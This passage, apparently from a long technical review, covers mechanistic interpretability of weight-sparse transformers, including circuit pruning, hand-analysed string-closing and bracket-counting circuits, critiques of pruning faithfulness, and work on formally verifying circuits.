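2. Add a penalty of c·k, where k is the number of nodes switched on. If c is 0.0001, the value from which the search for good settings starts, a node is worth keeping only if it lowers the task loss by more than 0.0001.
3. Compute gradients and adjust each τ.
4. After many such steps, adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches the target loss.

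The third step needs a workaround because an on-off switch has no useful gradient. For example, moving τ from −0.30 to −0.29 leaves the node off and the loss unchanged. The program therefore runs the model with the real switch but computes gradients as if the switch were a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. The resulting surrogate gradient indicates whether turning a node up would reduce the loss, so τ can move gradually until the node switches on.

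The search is sensitive to its settings, so Gao and colleagues used an automatic tuner that ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task. The early runs generally produced poor circuits, and later runs produced much better ones. The researchers also rescaled and shifted the pruned model's final scores, because a circuit can rank the two answers correctly and still be badly calibrated, but they say it's unclear whether this adjustment is justified in general. The method found much smaller circuits than a simpler one that ranks nodes by estimated effect on the loss, but it still tends to keep a few nodes that do almost nothing. The reported sizes are therefore upper limits on the size of the smallest circuit that would pass.

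Mean ablation has weaknesses, but it catches parts of a circuit that activation patching, a common alternative, misses. Patching replaces a node's activation with its value on the other prompt in the pair. In the variable-type task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so a node that carries the name has the same value in both, and patching it changes nothing. The method would leave that node out of the circuit, although the model can't do the task without identifying the variable. Gao and colleagues found it easier to get good scores with patching, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying.

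### Circuits about 16 times smaller

To compare sparse and dense models fairly, Gao and colleagues chose one of each with similar pretraining loss on code. They then pruned both to a range of target losses on the tasks and counted the edges in the resulting circuits. At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller by geometric mean across tasks, which keeps one very large circuit from dominating the result.

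Counting edges favours sparse models to some extent. If 20 neurons read from 20 channels in a dense model, the circuit has about 400 edges, because nearly every pair is connected. A sparse circuit with the same 40 nodes might have a few dozen. The 16-fold difference in edges is a reasonable measure of how many connections a person would have to examine, which is what matters for reading a circuit, but it doesn't mean that the sparse model uses a sixteenth as many neurons.

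Each of these circuits is sufficient for its task by construction, since the model still reaches the target loss with everything else ablated. But the full model may not rely on that circuit. For example, it might have two mechanisms for closing strings, and pruning might keep the one it normally uses less. Gao and colleagues therefore also ran the reverse test, ablating only the circuit's nodes. Performance on the tasks became much worse, so the circuits are also necessary, at least in the sense that nothing else in the model can fully replace them.

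### The string-closing circuit

A small circuit can still be hard to understand. Gao and colleagues examined three circuits by hand, choosing tasks that looked simple and spending about a day of a researcher's time on each. They removed leftover nodes that made no difference and used activation patching to check their descriptions of the rest.

The string-closing circuit is the cleanest. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and Gao and colleagues show them all in one diagram. Suppose the code so far is `print("hello`. The opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token, and so do the closing ones.

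| Stage | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| The first MLP layer detects quotes | Residual channels 205 and 207; neurons 2790 and 863 | 2 |
| The neurons write to the residual stream | Channels 985 and 460 | 4 |
| An attention head in layer 10 reads these channels | Channels 985 and 460 again; one query, one key and one value channel | 2 |
| The head writes its result | Channel 83 | 1 |

The embeddings put single quotes in one residual channel and double quotes in another. Neuron 2790 responds to single quotes and neuron 863 to double quotes. Both neurons write to channels 985 and 460. Channel 985 is positive after either kind of opening quote, so it works as a quote detector. Channel 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote, so it works as a quote-type classifier.

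The attention head uses the detector as its key. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends most to the position where the key is largest, which is the opening quote. The head uses the classifier as its value, so it copies the type of quote to the last position. The model then predicts `")` if channel 83 is positive, which means the string began with a double quote, and `')` if it is negative. As in Max-of-K, the QK circuit finds the relevant token and the OV circuit copies the needed information from it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, describes the same steps and adds that deleting these few edges makes the model fail.

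The query varies slightly. When Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value across all the training data, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token. Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, nearly six times as much. Treating the query as constant therefore keeps most of what it contributes, even on code unrelated to this task.

They also checked whether the nodes mean the same thing outside the task. On ordinary training data, channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They picked this example because it is so clean, and say that some other nodes have additional meanings.

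Forty-one edges connect the two neurons, the query-key pair and the value channel to the rest of the model. The explanation uses 9 of these, or 22 percent. The other 32 may serve other behaviours or do nothing useful. Gao and colleagues hope that, with so few edges to follow, someone could have found the circuit by looking at the weights, without writing a task first.

### Counting brackets by averaging

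In the second task, the model has to close a list with `]` if it is flat and `]]` if it is nested. The circuit comes from a different sparse model and works in two stages.

The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and a value channel in a layer 2 attention head adds them up into a signal that is active at every opening bracket. The head's query is almost zero, so all the scores are nearly equal and the softmax spreads attention evenly over the tokens so far. The head therefore writes the average of the bracket signal to channel 1249. This average is closer to the share of tokens that are opening brackets than to the list depth, which is what Gao and colleagues call it.

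A head in layer 4 turns this number into a yes-or-no answer. The head uses the depth as its query, and its attention sink is so strong that by default it attends to nothing. If there is only one token to attend to, that token gets 0.7 percent of the attention when its score is 5 below the sink's and 99.3 percent when it is 5 above. The head therefore writes almost nothing for a flat list and a clear positive value for a nested one, and the positive value leads the model to predict `]]`.

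Gao and colleagues kept this description short by removing layer 3 from the circuit and scaling up layer 2's output to compensate. Layer 3 also writes to channel 1249 and appears to amplify what layer 2 wrote. To test the simplification, they replaced layer 3's contribution in the full model with a multiple of layer 2's plus an offset. This raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero, so most of layer 3's contribution was redundant. They warn that using rescaling freely can hide superposition. They call themselves "reasonably confident" of this mechanism, but confident of the string-closing one.

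Gao and colleagues' simplified diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges. The six main channels have 283 edges in total, so the diagram uses just over 1 percent of them. The attention channels and neurons they left out have another 1,217. This circuit would have been hard to find by following edges, as they acknowledge.

### Predicting the model's mistakes

The averaging mechanism is a strange way to measure nesting, and it should fail in predictable ways. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model outputs `]]` whenever more than 15 percent of the tokens are opening brackets. It would correctly classify a flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens (10 percent) and a nested list with two in 10 (20 percent). But a stray opening bracket earlier in the code would raise the flat list's share to 2 in 11, or 18 percent, and the model would treat it as nested. It would also mistake a nested list with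 two opening brackets in 20 tokens for a flat one, since the share is only 10 percent.

Gao and colleagues tried both. For the first, they put a comment before a flat list:

`# Don't get distracted: [`
`values = [5, 3, 11, 3, 12`

The model closed the list with `]]`. In a second test, the full, unpruned model received nested lists with more and more elements, up to about 70. As the lists grew, the activation of channel 1249 shrank, and the model began to predict `]` instead of `]]`. Dense models of similar capability made the same mistake.

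These predictions are better evidence than the ablation results in one respect. Ablation tests use the kind of prompt for which the circuit was selected, while these predictions were tested on different inputs, where the model's good score on the task gave no reason to expect failure. But there were only two predictions, both from one circuit, and they concerned the direction of the error, not its exact size. They also show that a correct explanation can rule out a theorem, in this case that the model always closes flat lists correctly.

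### Tracking the type of a variable

In the third task, the code begins with `current = set()` or `current = ""`. Several lines later, the name `current` appears again, and the model has to continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string. This is difficult because the later `current` gives only the variable's name, and the type is in a separate token, `set()` or `""`, that doesn't include the name.

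The model seems to solve this with two attention heads. When it reads the first line, a head in layer 4 that attends to recent tokens copies the name `current` into the position of `set()`. That position now holds both the name and the type. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 uses it as a query to find the earlier position with the matching name and copies the type from there.

Gao and colleagues believe this is what happens, based on inspecting the circuit, and describe it as partially interpretable. The explanation involves four query-key channels and three value channels, which have 100 edges in total. They don't say how many of the 100 the explanation uses, so we can't compare that share with the 9 of 41 for string closing. They think this circuit might be hard to understand without data from the task.

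### Explaining one weight at a time

All three explanations depend on someone choosing a behaviour first, and the same weight could do something else on inputs that no task covers. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, starts from the weights instead. It identifies the inputs on which a single nonzero weight matters, using text similar to the model's whole training data.

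They sampled weights from the MLP layers of four models: OpenAI's sparse Python model, Drori's sparse model of short stories, its dense counterpart, and Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on a broad mixture of text. They set each weight to zero in turn and recorded how much the model's predictions changed at each position in the text. They collected the positions that made up 90 percent of the total change, with eight tokens of context on each side. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then wrote 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions, each of which takes a position in the text and returns true if the weight should matter there.

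To score a description, they compare the model's loss in several conditions. Let L₀ be the loss of the intact model and L₁ the loss when the weight is zero everywhere. Let L_f be the loss when the weight works only where the description is true. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀).

The inverse score uses the same formula, but with the weight active only where the description is false. A good description has high recovery and a low inverse score. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If restoring it only where the description is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the description is false lowers the loss to 2.3408, the inverse score is 0.2. The overall score is the smaller of recovery and one minus the inverse score, here 0.8, and a description passes at 0.75.

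A function that always returns true would get a perfect score, so the description is allowed to apply to at most half of all positions. A description that picked half of the positions at random would score about 0.5 and fail. This limit matters more than the inverse score, which adds little because recovery and inverse nearly add up to one in the examples that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give (0.34 and 0.65, or 0.94 and 0.07).

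One weight in the Python model matters almost only at the words `import` and `from`. Removing it raises the loss by 0.00042, and restoring it at just those two words undoes essentially all of the increase. Most of the successful descriptions are similarly simple and involve a single token or its neighbour.

The study also includes the two neurons from the string-closing circuit. The weight from channel 207 to neuron 863 scored 0.99, and the weight from channel 205 to neuron 2790 scored 0.98. Both descriptions concern quotation marks. These results support the circuit explanation, using ordinary code and a different method. But another weight into neuron 863 scored zero, and another into neuron 2790 scored 0.34, so even these neurons have inputs that nobody has explained.

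A neuron's input weights can give a more detailed picture than the neuron as a whole. One neuron in Drori's sparse model looks like a detector for speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered". Some of its input weights respond to those verbs, but others lower its activation for "thought" and "believed", and several respond to commas and full stops.

### Why the strictest figures are the lowest

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim divided each body of text into 12 slices. They wrote and selected the descriptions using the first slice, tested them once on another, and tested them again on the remaining ten.

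| Model | Same slice | One new slice | Ten new slices (robust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The first column is the least strict because each description is scored on the text used to write it. With 100 candidates, some fit that text partly by luck, and choosing the highest scorer favours those. Testing on a new slice removes this advantage, but a single test is still noisy. A description whose true average is 0.70 may score 0.80 on one slice and pass. A description counts as robust only if it averages at least 0.75 over ten slices and its score is too high to be explained by noise.

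The conference abstract of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones, which are the figures for one new slice. The abstract of the longer paper gives 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, which doesn't match any column of its results. The columns may not cover the same weights. If the paper's standard errors are the usual ones for a percentage, the first two figures for OpenAI's model come from about 150 weights and the robust figure from about 440.

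The gap between sparse and dense models is more trustworthy than any single percentage. Drori's two models have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories, and the robust rate is about six times higher in the sparse one. The four models also ranked in the same order when other language models wrote the descriptions. But the percentages changed by up to 30 points, and stronger language models produced higher ones, so the percentages partly measure the describer's skill.

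The choice of text may have lowered the figure for OpenAI's model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used CodeParrot, a public collection of Python code, in place of the original training data. The model's loss on CodeParrot was 2.34, while Gao and colleagues show losses of roughly 0.9 to 1.3 for their sparse models on their training data. Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the internals of models, had a related problem when it labelled neurons and channels in the same model. Existing Python datasets contained words the model had never learned, so the strongest activations were impossible to interpret until Neuronpedia simplified the code.

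### The unexplained majority

By the strictest measure, 85 percent of the nonzero weights in one sparse model and about 90 percent in the other have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the great majority of all the weights do have an explanation, because zeros are trivially interpretable. But the zeros contribute nothing to the model's behaviour, so a complete account of that behaviour has to explain the nonzero weights.

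Some of those weights may have a simple role that the method can't express. For example, one weight makes the model less likely to close a string too early. When the descriptions could mention only the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When they could also mention the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. The method would still fail to describe a weight that depends on something further back, or on the meaning of a passage, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their figures as a lower bound.

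Other weights, including 66 of the 86 nonzero inputs to the speech-verb neuron, have effects too small to distinguish from noise. In the sparse models, only about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss have a robust description, though this is higher than the rate for all weights.

Gaps in the explanations also add up when a computation uses several weights. If 15 percent of weights were explained and these were scattered at random, a neuron with four inputs would have all four explained only about once in 2,000 cases. In practice the explained weights probably cluster, since each of the nine inputs to one digit-detecting neuron got its own description, some for one-digit numbers and others for two or three digits. But these descriptions cover only when a weight matters. To know what the neuron computes, someone would still have to work out how the nine contributions combine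 and what later layers do with the result.

The same weights would make a proof harder, because it would have to bound their effect even on rare inputs. OpenAI acknowledges that much of what its sparse models compute remains uninterpreted.

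## Whether the extracted circuits are faithful, and how far they are from proofs

A circuit that passes an ablation test can still differ from the mechanism the intact model uses. Pruning searches an enormous number of possible circuits for one that scores well under ablation, and it may find one that works only under ablation. Drori looked for this problem in a replication published in February 2026.

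### A replication on three language tasks

Drori used the two-layer models trained on SimpleStories, three of them sparse and one dense, and wrote three tasks:

- **Pronouns.** After "when Leo ran home," the model has to predict "he".
- **Indirect objects.** After "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", it has to predict "him", which matches the first name.
- **Question marks.** It has to end a sentence from the stories with a question mark or a full stop.

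The names are the ten most common in the stories, five male and five female. The third task uses only sentences that the dense model gets right with some confidence.

Drori's pruning method was close to the original, except that it set ablated nodes to zero instead of their average. Using zero usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss. For the pronoun and indirect-object tasks, all three sparse models had circuits with fewer nodes than the dense model's. For question marks, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. The main finding of Gao and colleagues therefore mostly held up on different text and tasks.

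The circuits also looked readable. In one indirect-object circuit, an attention head attends mainly to the start of the prompt, where the first name appears, and copies that name's gender to the last position. If the name is female, this lowers the score for "him".

### Evidence that pruning finds circuits the model doesn't use

Drori then replaced the pronoun task with a nonsense version, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Nothing in the stories would teach a model this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, or a probability of about 95 percent on the target word. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Drori found the difference somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few.

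The size of the search makes this less surprising. There are about 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, and some of those combinations will produce an output that the whole model never would. Earlier researchers found masks that made vision networks with random weights perform well. A small circuit with a low loss is therefore weak evidence about the model it came from.

Another pronoun circuit leaves out a step that the model takes. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit includes this head but none of its query or key nodes, so all the attention scores are equal and the head attends evenly to every token. The circuit still works because the head's value nodes are active almost only on names, so the average over all tokens carries the name's gender. Someone who read this circuit would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't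 locate the name.

Pruning also changed what some nodes represent. One node in an indirect-object circuit is negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original. Another encodes the gender of the first name at the end of the prompt, but only after pruning. A node in a question-mark circuit separates questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. These three examples were hand-picked, so they show that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

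The most systematic test used the indirect-object task. Drori pruned with prompts in which the two names always had opposite genders. Two rules fit all of these prompts: choose the pronoun that matches the first name, or choose the one that doesn't match the second. The rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. After "when Leo was at the store, Samuel urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

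The full model gives the right answer a mean probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender ones, so it can't be relying on the second rule. Drori ran pruning 100 times with different starting masks and data orders, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits had the second rule and gave the right answer a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts.

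Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would presumably fix this case. But someone has to think of the wrong rule before they can add prompts that exclude it, and they may not think of it when the behaviour is less familiar. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so a researcher who pruned once could have ended up with either explanation.

### How normalisation can help a small circuit

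Layer normalisation may be part of the explanation. It divides the residual stream by its size before the model computes its final scores. Suppose 20 nodes each add 1 to the direction that favours the right answer, and the residual stream has size 10. After normalisation, their combined contribution is 20/10 = 2. A circuit with only two of these nodes should contribute 2/10 = 0.2. But if ablating everything else shrinks the residual stream to size 1, the two nodes contribute 2/1 = 2, as much as all 20 did in the full model.

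Drori measured the residual stream just before the final normalisation and found that pruning does shrink it. Drori then removed the advantage by using the original model's normalisation divisors in the pruned model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

Fixing the divisors didn't reliably make the circuits more faithful. It improved answers on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels but worsened them in the model with 1,024, which surprised Drori. The 100 runs for each model shared one set of tuned pruning settings, so a lucky or unlucky choice of settings could explain the difference.

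The models that Gao and colleagues trained also divide by the overall size, so the same thing could happen there. Mean ablation probably reduces the effect, because ablated nodes keep their average values and the residual stream should shrink less. But their method also rescales the final scores after pruning, which gives a small circuit another way to make up for weak contributions.

### What the results count against

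Drori says explicitly that these findings show a flaw in the pruning algorithm and are little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. The models may well contain simple mechanisms that a better search would find. Drori also came to doubt the switch from mean ablation to zero ablation, which had looked like an improvement because it made the circuits smaller. Mean ablation might have been more faithful, but the circuits found with it needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name.

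The criticism applies less strongly to the circuits that Gao and colleagues examined by hand, because some of the evidence for them comes from intact models. Long nested lists misled the unpruned model in the way expected from the bracket circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim zeroed single weights in an otherwise complete model and found that two of the weights in the string-closing circuit mattered at quotation marks, consistent with their role in the circuit.

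The 16-fold difference in circuit size has no such support, because it depends on automatic pruning for every task. Drori recommends finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. No published work appears to have done this check yet.

A good measure of faithfulness is hard to find. Drori tried ranking all the nodes by how much the task loss rises when each one is ablated, then counting how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on almost every input and had no obvious meaning. Drori suspects that they act like a constant, keeping the activations in their usual range, in which case an explanation could reasonably leave them out.

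### Stricter tests than mean ablation

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the standard of causal scrubbing, a test that Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022. Under this test, if an explanation treats two values of a node as equivalent, swapping them must not affect performance. If it treats a node as irrelevant, replacing the node's value with one from any other piece of training text must not affect performance either.

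For the string-closing circuit, the first requirement means that the quote-type signal from one double-quoted string should work equally well in any other double-quoted string. The second requirement is stricter than mean ablation. For example, if a node outside the circuit is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, mean ablation fixes it at 0, a value it never takes. The circuit may work when the node is 0 but fail when it is +1 and when it is −1.

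In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found the second requirement much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They studied the first indirectly by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values, which should do no harm if a node only signals whether something is present. This often worked, though the results were noisy. Adding zero weights made nodes easier to restrict to two values, but so did allowing more nonzero weights in a model of fixed size, which makes circuits larger. So the models with the smallest circuits aren't necessarily the ones whose nodes have the simplest meanings.

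They still think mean ablation is a reasonable substitute. Unusual activations can affect the result only if the circuit depends on the nodes that were supposed to be irrelevant, and they expect such activations to hurt performance far more often than they help. That is plausible for an ablation chosen at random, but pruning selects the ablation with the lowest loss, so it will favour the rare cases where unusual activations help. Drori's nonsense circuit looks like one of these cases, although it came from zero ablation and so isn't direct evidence about mean ablation.

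A researcher who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler components, replied to Drori with a similar diagnosis. They argued that in a large network, one can ablate many important nodes whose effects cancel, and so get almost any result from a small circuit. They suggested ablating different subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, chosen either at random or adversarially to do the most harm.

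For example, suppose two nodes outside the circuit change the right answer's score by +3 and −3. Ablating both changes nothing, so the usual test can't detect that either matters. If a separate coin toss decides whether to ablate each node, exactly one is ablated half of the time, and the score then changes by 3. The researcher says this method also removes the need to fix the divisors in layer normalisation, presumably because much of the network stays active in each trial.

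An unrestricted adversary would make even a faithful circuit fail the test. If 1,000 irrelevant nodes each move the score by 0.01, half of them up and half down on any one input, their effects cancel. But an adversary that can choose separately for each input will ablate the 500 that raise the score, lowering it by 5. The researcher's group therefore makes the adversary choose one ablation scheme for a whole batch of inputs, so that it can't exploit the noise in each one.

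A proof can't use this restriction, because it has to hold on each individual input, including any on which most of the small contributions happen to point in the wrong direction. A circuit could therefore pass the best adversarial test and still be far from giving a useful bound. The leftover weights in Max-of-K were harmless in practice but hard to prove things about for the same reason.

### What a theorem about closing strings would require

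The string-closing circuit is a good candidate for a proof because it is so small. A theorem would need a stated set of inputs, such as every prompt that consists of `print`, an opening `("` or `('`, and ten tokens without quotation marks. The theorem would be that the closing token that matches the opening quote always gets a higher logit than the other closing token. With a vocabulary of 2,048, there are about 10³³ such prompts, so nobody could run the model on all of them.

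The theorem assumes no further quotation marks because, judging by the circuit, it would otherwise be false. If a double-quoted string contains the token `('`, the quote detector responds to both that token and the opening quote. The head would then average two opposite signals and might close the string with either kind of quotation mark.

The ablation results do not help with the proof, because they are averages over a sample. For example, holding the query constant raises the loss by 0.000026 per token, but that rise could also come from a 13-fold fall in the probability of the right token at one position in 100,000, with no change anywhere else. The proof requires the smallest value the query can take on any allowed input.

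The proof would have to establish four things:

1. The two neurons respond correctly to the opening quote, whatever arrives through their other connections.
2. Channels 985 and 460 still carry the right signals when the attention head reads them, although other layers can write to those channels in between.
3. The head puts enough attention on the opening quote, whatever the other ten tokens are.
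4. Nothing else that reaches the output outweighs what the head writes to channel 83.

Weight sparsity makes several of these easier. The circuit's neurons and attention channels have only 32 unused connections for the proof to bound, while in a dense model of the same width they would have 16,384 connections.

The effect of the unused connections is also easier to bound. After normalisation, the vector that a neuron reads has a length of at most √2,048, or about 45. If a neuron has four unused input weights of 0.1 each, they can change its input by at most 0.2 × 45 = 9. With 2,048 weights of the same size, the limit would be about 205. A limit of 9 is a far better starting point, but it may still be too large for a useful proof, because it allows for the whole vector being concentrated in those four channels.

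Sparse matrices also take much less computation to multiply. Multiplying four matrices of width 2,048 takes about 26 billion multiplications if they are dense, but fewer than 60,000 if each row has only two nonzero weights. A proof could then use the exact product, as long as no nonlinear step comes between the matrices.

A sparse model has few channels to check at the output. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the unembedding connects each token to only about two of the 2,048 residual channels on average. Channels not connected to either closing token can affect the choice between them only through later layers.

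The softmax is no easier than before. If the opening quote's attention score is at least g higher than every other score, and there are n other tokens, it receives at least

1 / (1 + n·e^(−g))

of the attention. With a lead of 5, this is about 94 percent for ten other tokens, but only 37 percent for 255, which would fill the model's context. A proof for longer prompts needs a larger lead, and the worst-case lead could be much smaller than the typical one.

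Normalisation is a bigger obstacle. The Max-of-K models that Gross described to Filan have none, but in the sparse models every layer divides its input by a number that depends on all 2,048 residual channels. The strength of the quote detector therefore depends on channels that have no direct connection to the circuit. The last division matters less. Dividing two logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger, so this division matters only because the model adds the bigram table's entries afterwards.

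Activation sparsity adds an obstacle to verification that most dense models don't have. The quote detector is set to zero if 512 other channels are larger, so the proof has to rule this out for every prompt. The neurons also use GELU, and curved activation functions like it are harder for verifiers to handle than ReLUs.

The proof still has to account for the many small contributions from outside the circuit. Any layer can add to channel 83. Sparsity limits how many neurons write to it directly, but those neurons have their own inputs, and the bounds on them compound from layer to layer. Mean ablation replaces all of this activity with constants, while a proof has to trace it back to the prompt or assume worst-case values.

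A theorem about the 12-node circuit alone, with constants in place of everything else, would be easy to prove. But it would apply to the model only if someone also bounded the difference between the circuit and the model.

### Circuits certified by a verifier

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) bound the difference between a circuit's outputs and the full network's, but only for small image networks. They combine the full network and a copy of the circuit into one network and use α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a tolerance δ. They find the circuit with a simple search that starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the verifier can still prove the bound.

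They certify two kinds of agreement. For input robustness, the nodes outside the circuit have fixed values, and the circuit must agree with the network on every image in a small neighbourhood. For patching robustness, the image is fixed, and the nodes outside the circuit may take any values that the network produces on a continuous region of inputs. Patching robustness is a much stricter version of an ablation test because it covers infinitely many replacement values.

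Hadad and colleagues checked whether ordinary circuits, found with zero or mean ablation, meet the patching requirement. The circuits' components are neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets, which include GTSRB (photographs of traffic signs) and TaxiNet (images used to guide a taxiing aircraft).

| Images | Robust, zero ablation | Robust, mean ablation | Components, mean ablation | Components, certified | Time to certify |
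|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 64.1 | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 19.2 | 17.0 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.4 | 5.4 | 176 s |

Between about a third and two thirds of the mean-ablated circuits met the requirement. The certified circuits were about the same size, and all of them met it by construction. This suggests that ordinary pruning often misses a faithful circuit even when one of similar size exists. If the same were true of language models, sparse models could contain small, faithful circuits even if Drori's criticism of pruning is right. The certified searches took longer than the ordinary ones, which finished in well under a second.

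Hadad and colleagues also give a toy example in which two nodes compute the same thing and cancel at the output. Removing either one alone breaks the circuit, but removing both does not, so a search that removes one node at a time keeps both. They prove that this can't happen if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Requiring both kinds of robustness guarantees this condition if the replacement values cover a wide enough range and can be combined freely.

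*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses "certified" in a different sense, to mean that a circuit stays the same when someone edits the examples used to find it. The method deletes examples at random many times, reruns the search each time, and keeps the components that nearly always appear. If each example has a 90 percent chance of deletion and a component must appear in more than 95 percent of the runs, the decision to keep it provably survives any five insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, apart from a small chance of sampling error.

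Anani and colleagues applied this certification to GPT-2 Small, among other models, and got circuits with up to 80 percent fewer edges and the same or better accuracy. Certification would help with circuits that vary from run to run, but it doesn't compare the circuit with the model's computation. If a pruning method returned the wrong pronoun rule every time, that rule would still be certified.

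### The closest attempt to join circuits and proofs

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, comes closest to a theorem about string closing. Its first experiments use a transformer with about 8,000 weights, trained to choose the right closing quote or bracket. Each task has only 128 possible inputs. A solver proved that the extracted circuits always give the right answer, that irrelevant changes to the prompt don't affect them, that every connection matters on at least one input, and that small changes to the final residual vector don't alter the answer.

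Somani then moved to a densely trained model of about GPT-2's size and removed several obstacles to a proof. Somani replaced softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear, and GELU with LeakyReLU. Further training made it possible to remove all 25 normalisation steps, which raised the loss by only 0.0087.

Finding an exact circuit was still difficult. A quote circuit with 17 connections gave the right answer on 511 of 512 new prompts. This is an excellent result for an ablation test, but one failure refutes a claim that the circuit is right on every prompt. For brackets, the only circuit that got all 512 right included all 144 of the model's attention heads.

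Somani therefore built a circuit instead of finding one, replacing the query and key calculations in two attention heads with a short program that selects tokens by identity and position. Further training adjusted only those heads' value and output weights. The final circuit needs only one of the two heads and has three connections, which run from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the head, and from the head to the output. It resembles the string-closing circuit in OpenAI's sparse model in broad outline.

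The verifier proved the same four properties for this circuit on 1,280 listed prompts, in 67 seconds. Without a final normalisation, robustness has a simple formula. If the right token leads the wrong one by a margin m, and their unembedding vectors differ by u, then no change of up to ε in each entry of the residual vector can reverse the answer as long as

m > ε · Σ|uᵢ|.

The smallest ε at which any of the 1,280 answers could change was about 0.015.

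This is a proof about part of a language-model-sized network, but it covers very little. The prompts are a finite list, so running the circuit on each of them would also show that it answers correctly. The solver adds the guarantee about continuous changes. Somani also reports an input outside the list that the circuit gets wrong.

The full model also does not depend on the circuit. Before any heads were replaced, the model still gave 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correctly with both heads ablated, because it has another way to do the task. The theorem proves that the constructed circuit closes strings correctly, but not how the original model does it.

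Somani also tested explanations of circuits derived from the sparse models of Gao and colleagues, but the proofs cover imitations of the circuits, not the sparse weights. Somani trained a small ReLU network to imitate each circuit on a set of short, simplified inputs, then used a solver to compare the network with a simple program. The solver proved that the bracket program matched its network on every input in the set. The quote program had agreed with all the examples used to choose it, but the solver found a three-token input on which the program gave the wrong type of quote.

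No one appears to have published a proved bound on the behaviour of a weight-sparse language model itself. Somani suggests combining sparse pretraining with this kind of verification as future work. A sparsely pretrained model could in principle also use sparsemax and LeakyReLU and omit normalisation, which would remove some of the main obstacles to a string-closing theorem. It is unknown whether such a model would still train well with so few weights.

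## Other training pressures toward simple mechanisms

Besides limiting the number of nonzero weights, developers can push a network towards simplicity by penalising large weights, high-rank matrices, long connections, links between modules, or the number of active neurons. Each penalty targets a different kind of simplicity, so it matters which kind a short proof requires.

### Compressing the computation, not the network

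Gross told Filan that a compact proof compresses the computation of running the network on every input, not the description of the network.

A brute-force proof takes roughly as many operations as the number of parameters multiplied by the number of inputs. Gross's target for a good explanation is roughly the sum of the two, which means going over the parameters once and the inputs once. With a million nonzero weights and a billion inputs, that is about 10⁹ operations instead of 10¹⁵. Ten times as many weights would add less than 1 percent to the sum, so a larger network is worth having if it brings the proof closer to the target. Gross gives the example of widening a network and training it to be sparse, which makes it longer to describe but can greatly reduce the computation on each input.

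Weight sparsity shows how far the two aims can diverge. To describe a weight-sparse network, one has to say which of its N weights are nonzero, which takes about

L0 · log₂(eN / L0)

bits, where e is about 2.718. For one million nonzero weights, that is about 4.8 million bits if N is 10 million and 11.4 million bits if N is one billion. The values of the weights take up the same space in both cases. The wider network therefore has the longer description, although it may have simpler circuits.

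*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes training on description length directly, by minimising |H| + |D:H|. Here |H| is the number of bits needed to encode the network, and |D:H| is the number needed to encode the data with the network's help. The second term is equivalent to the usual prediction loss. This objective discourages a network from memorising accidental patterns, but if the two networks above predicted equally well, minimising it would select the narrower one.

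### Five penalties on the weights

Most simplicity penalties are easier to compute than a description length. Each of these adds a term to the loss, and λ sets its strength:

- **L1:** λ · Σ|w|, the sum of the absolute weights.
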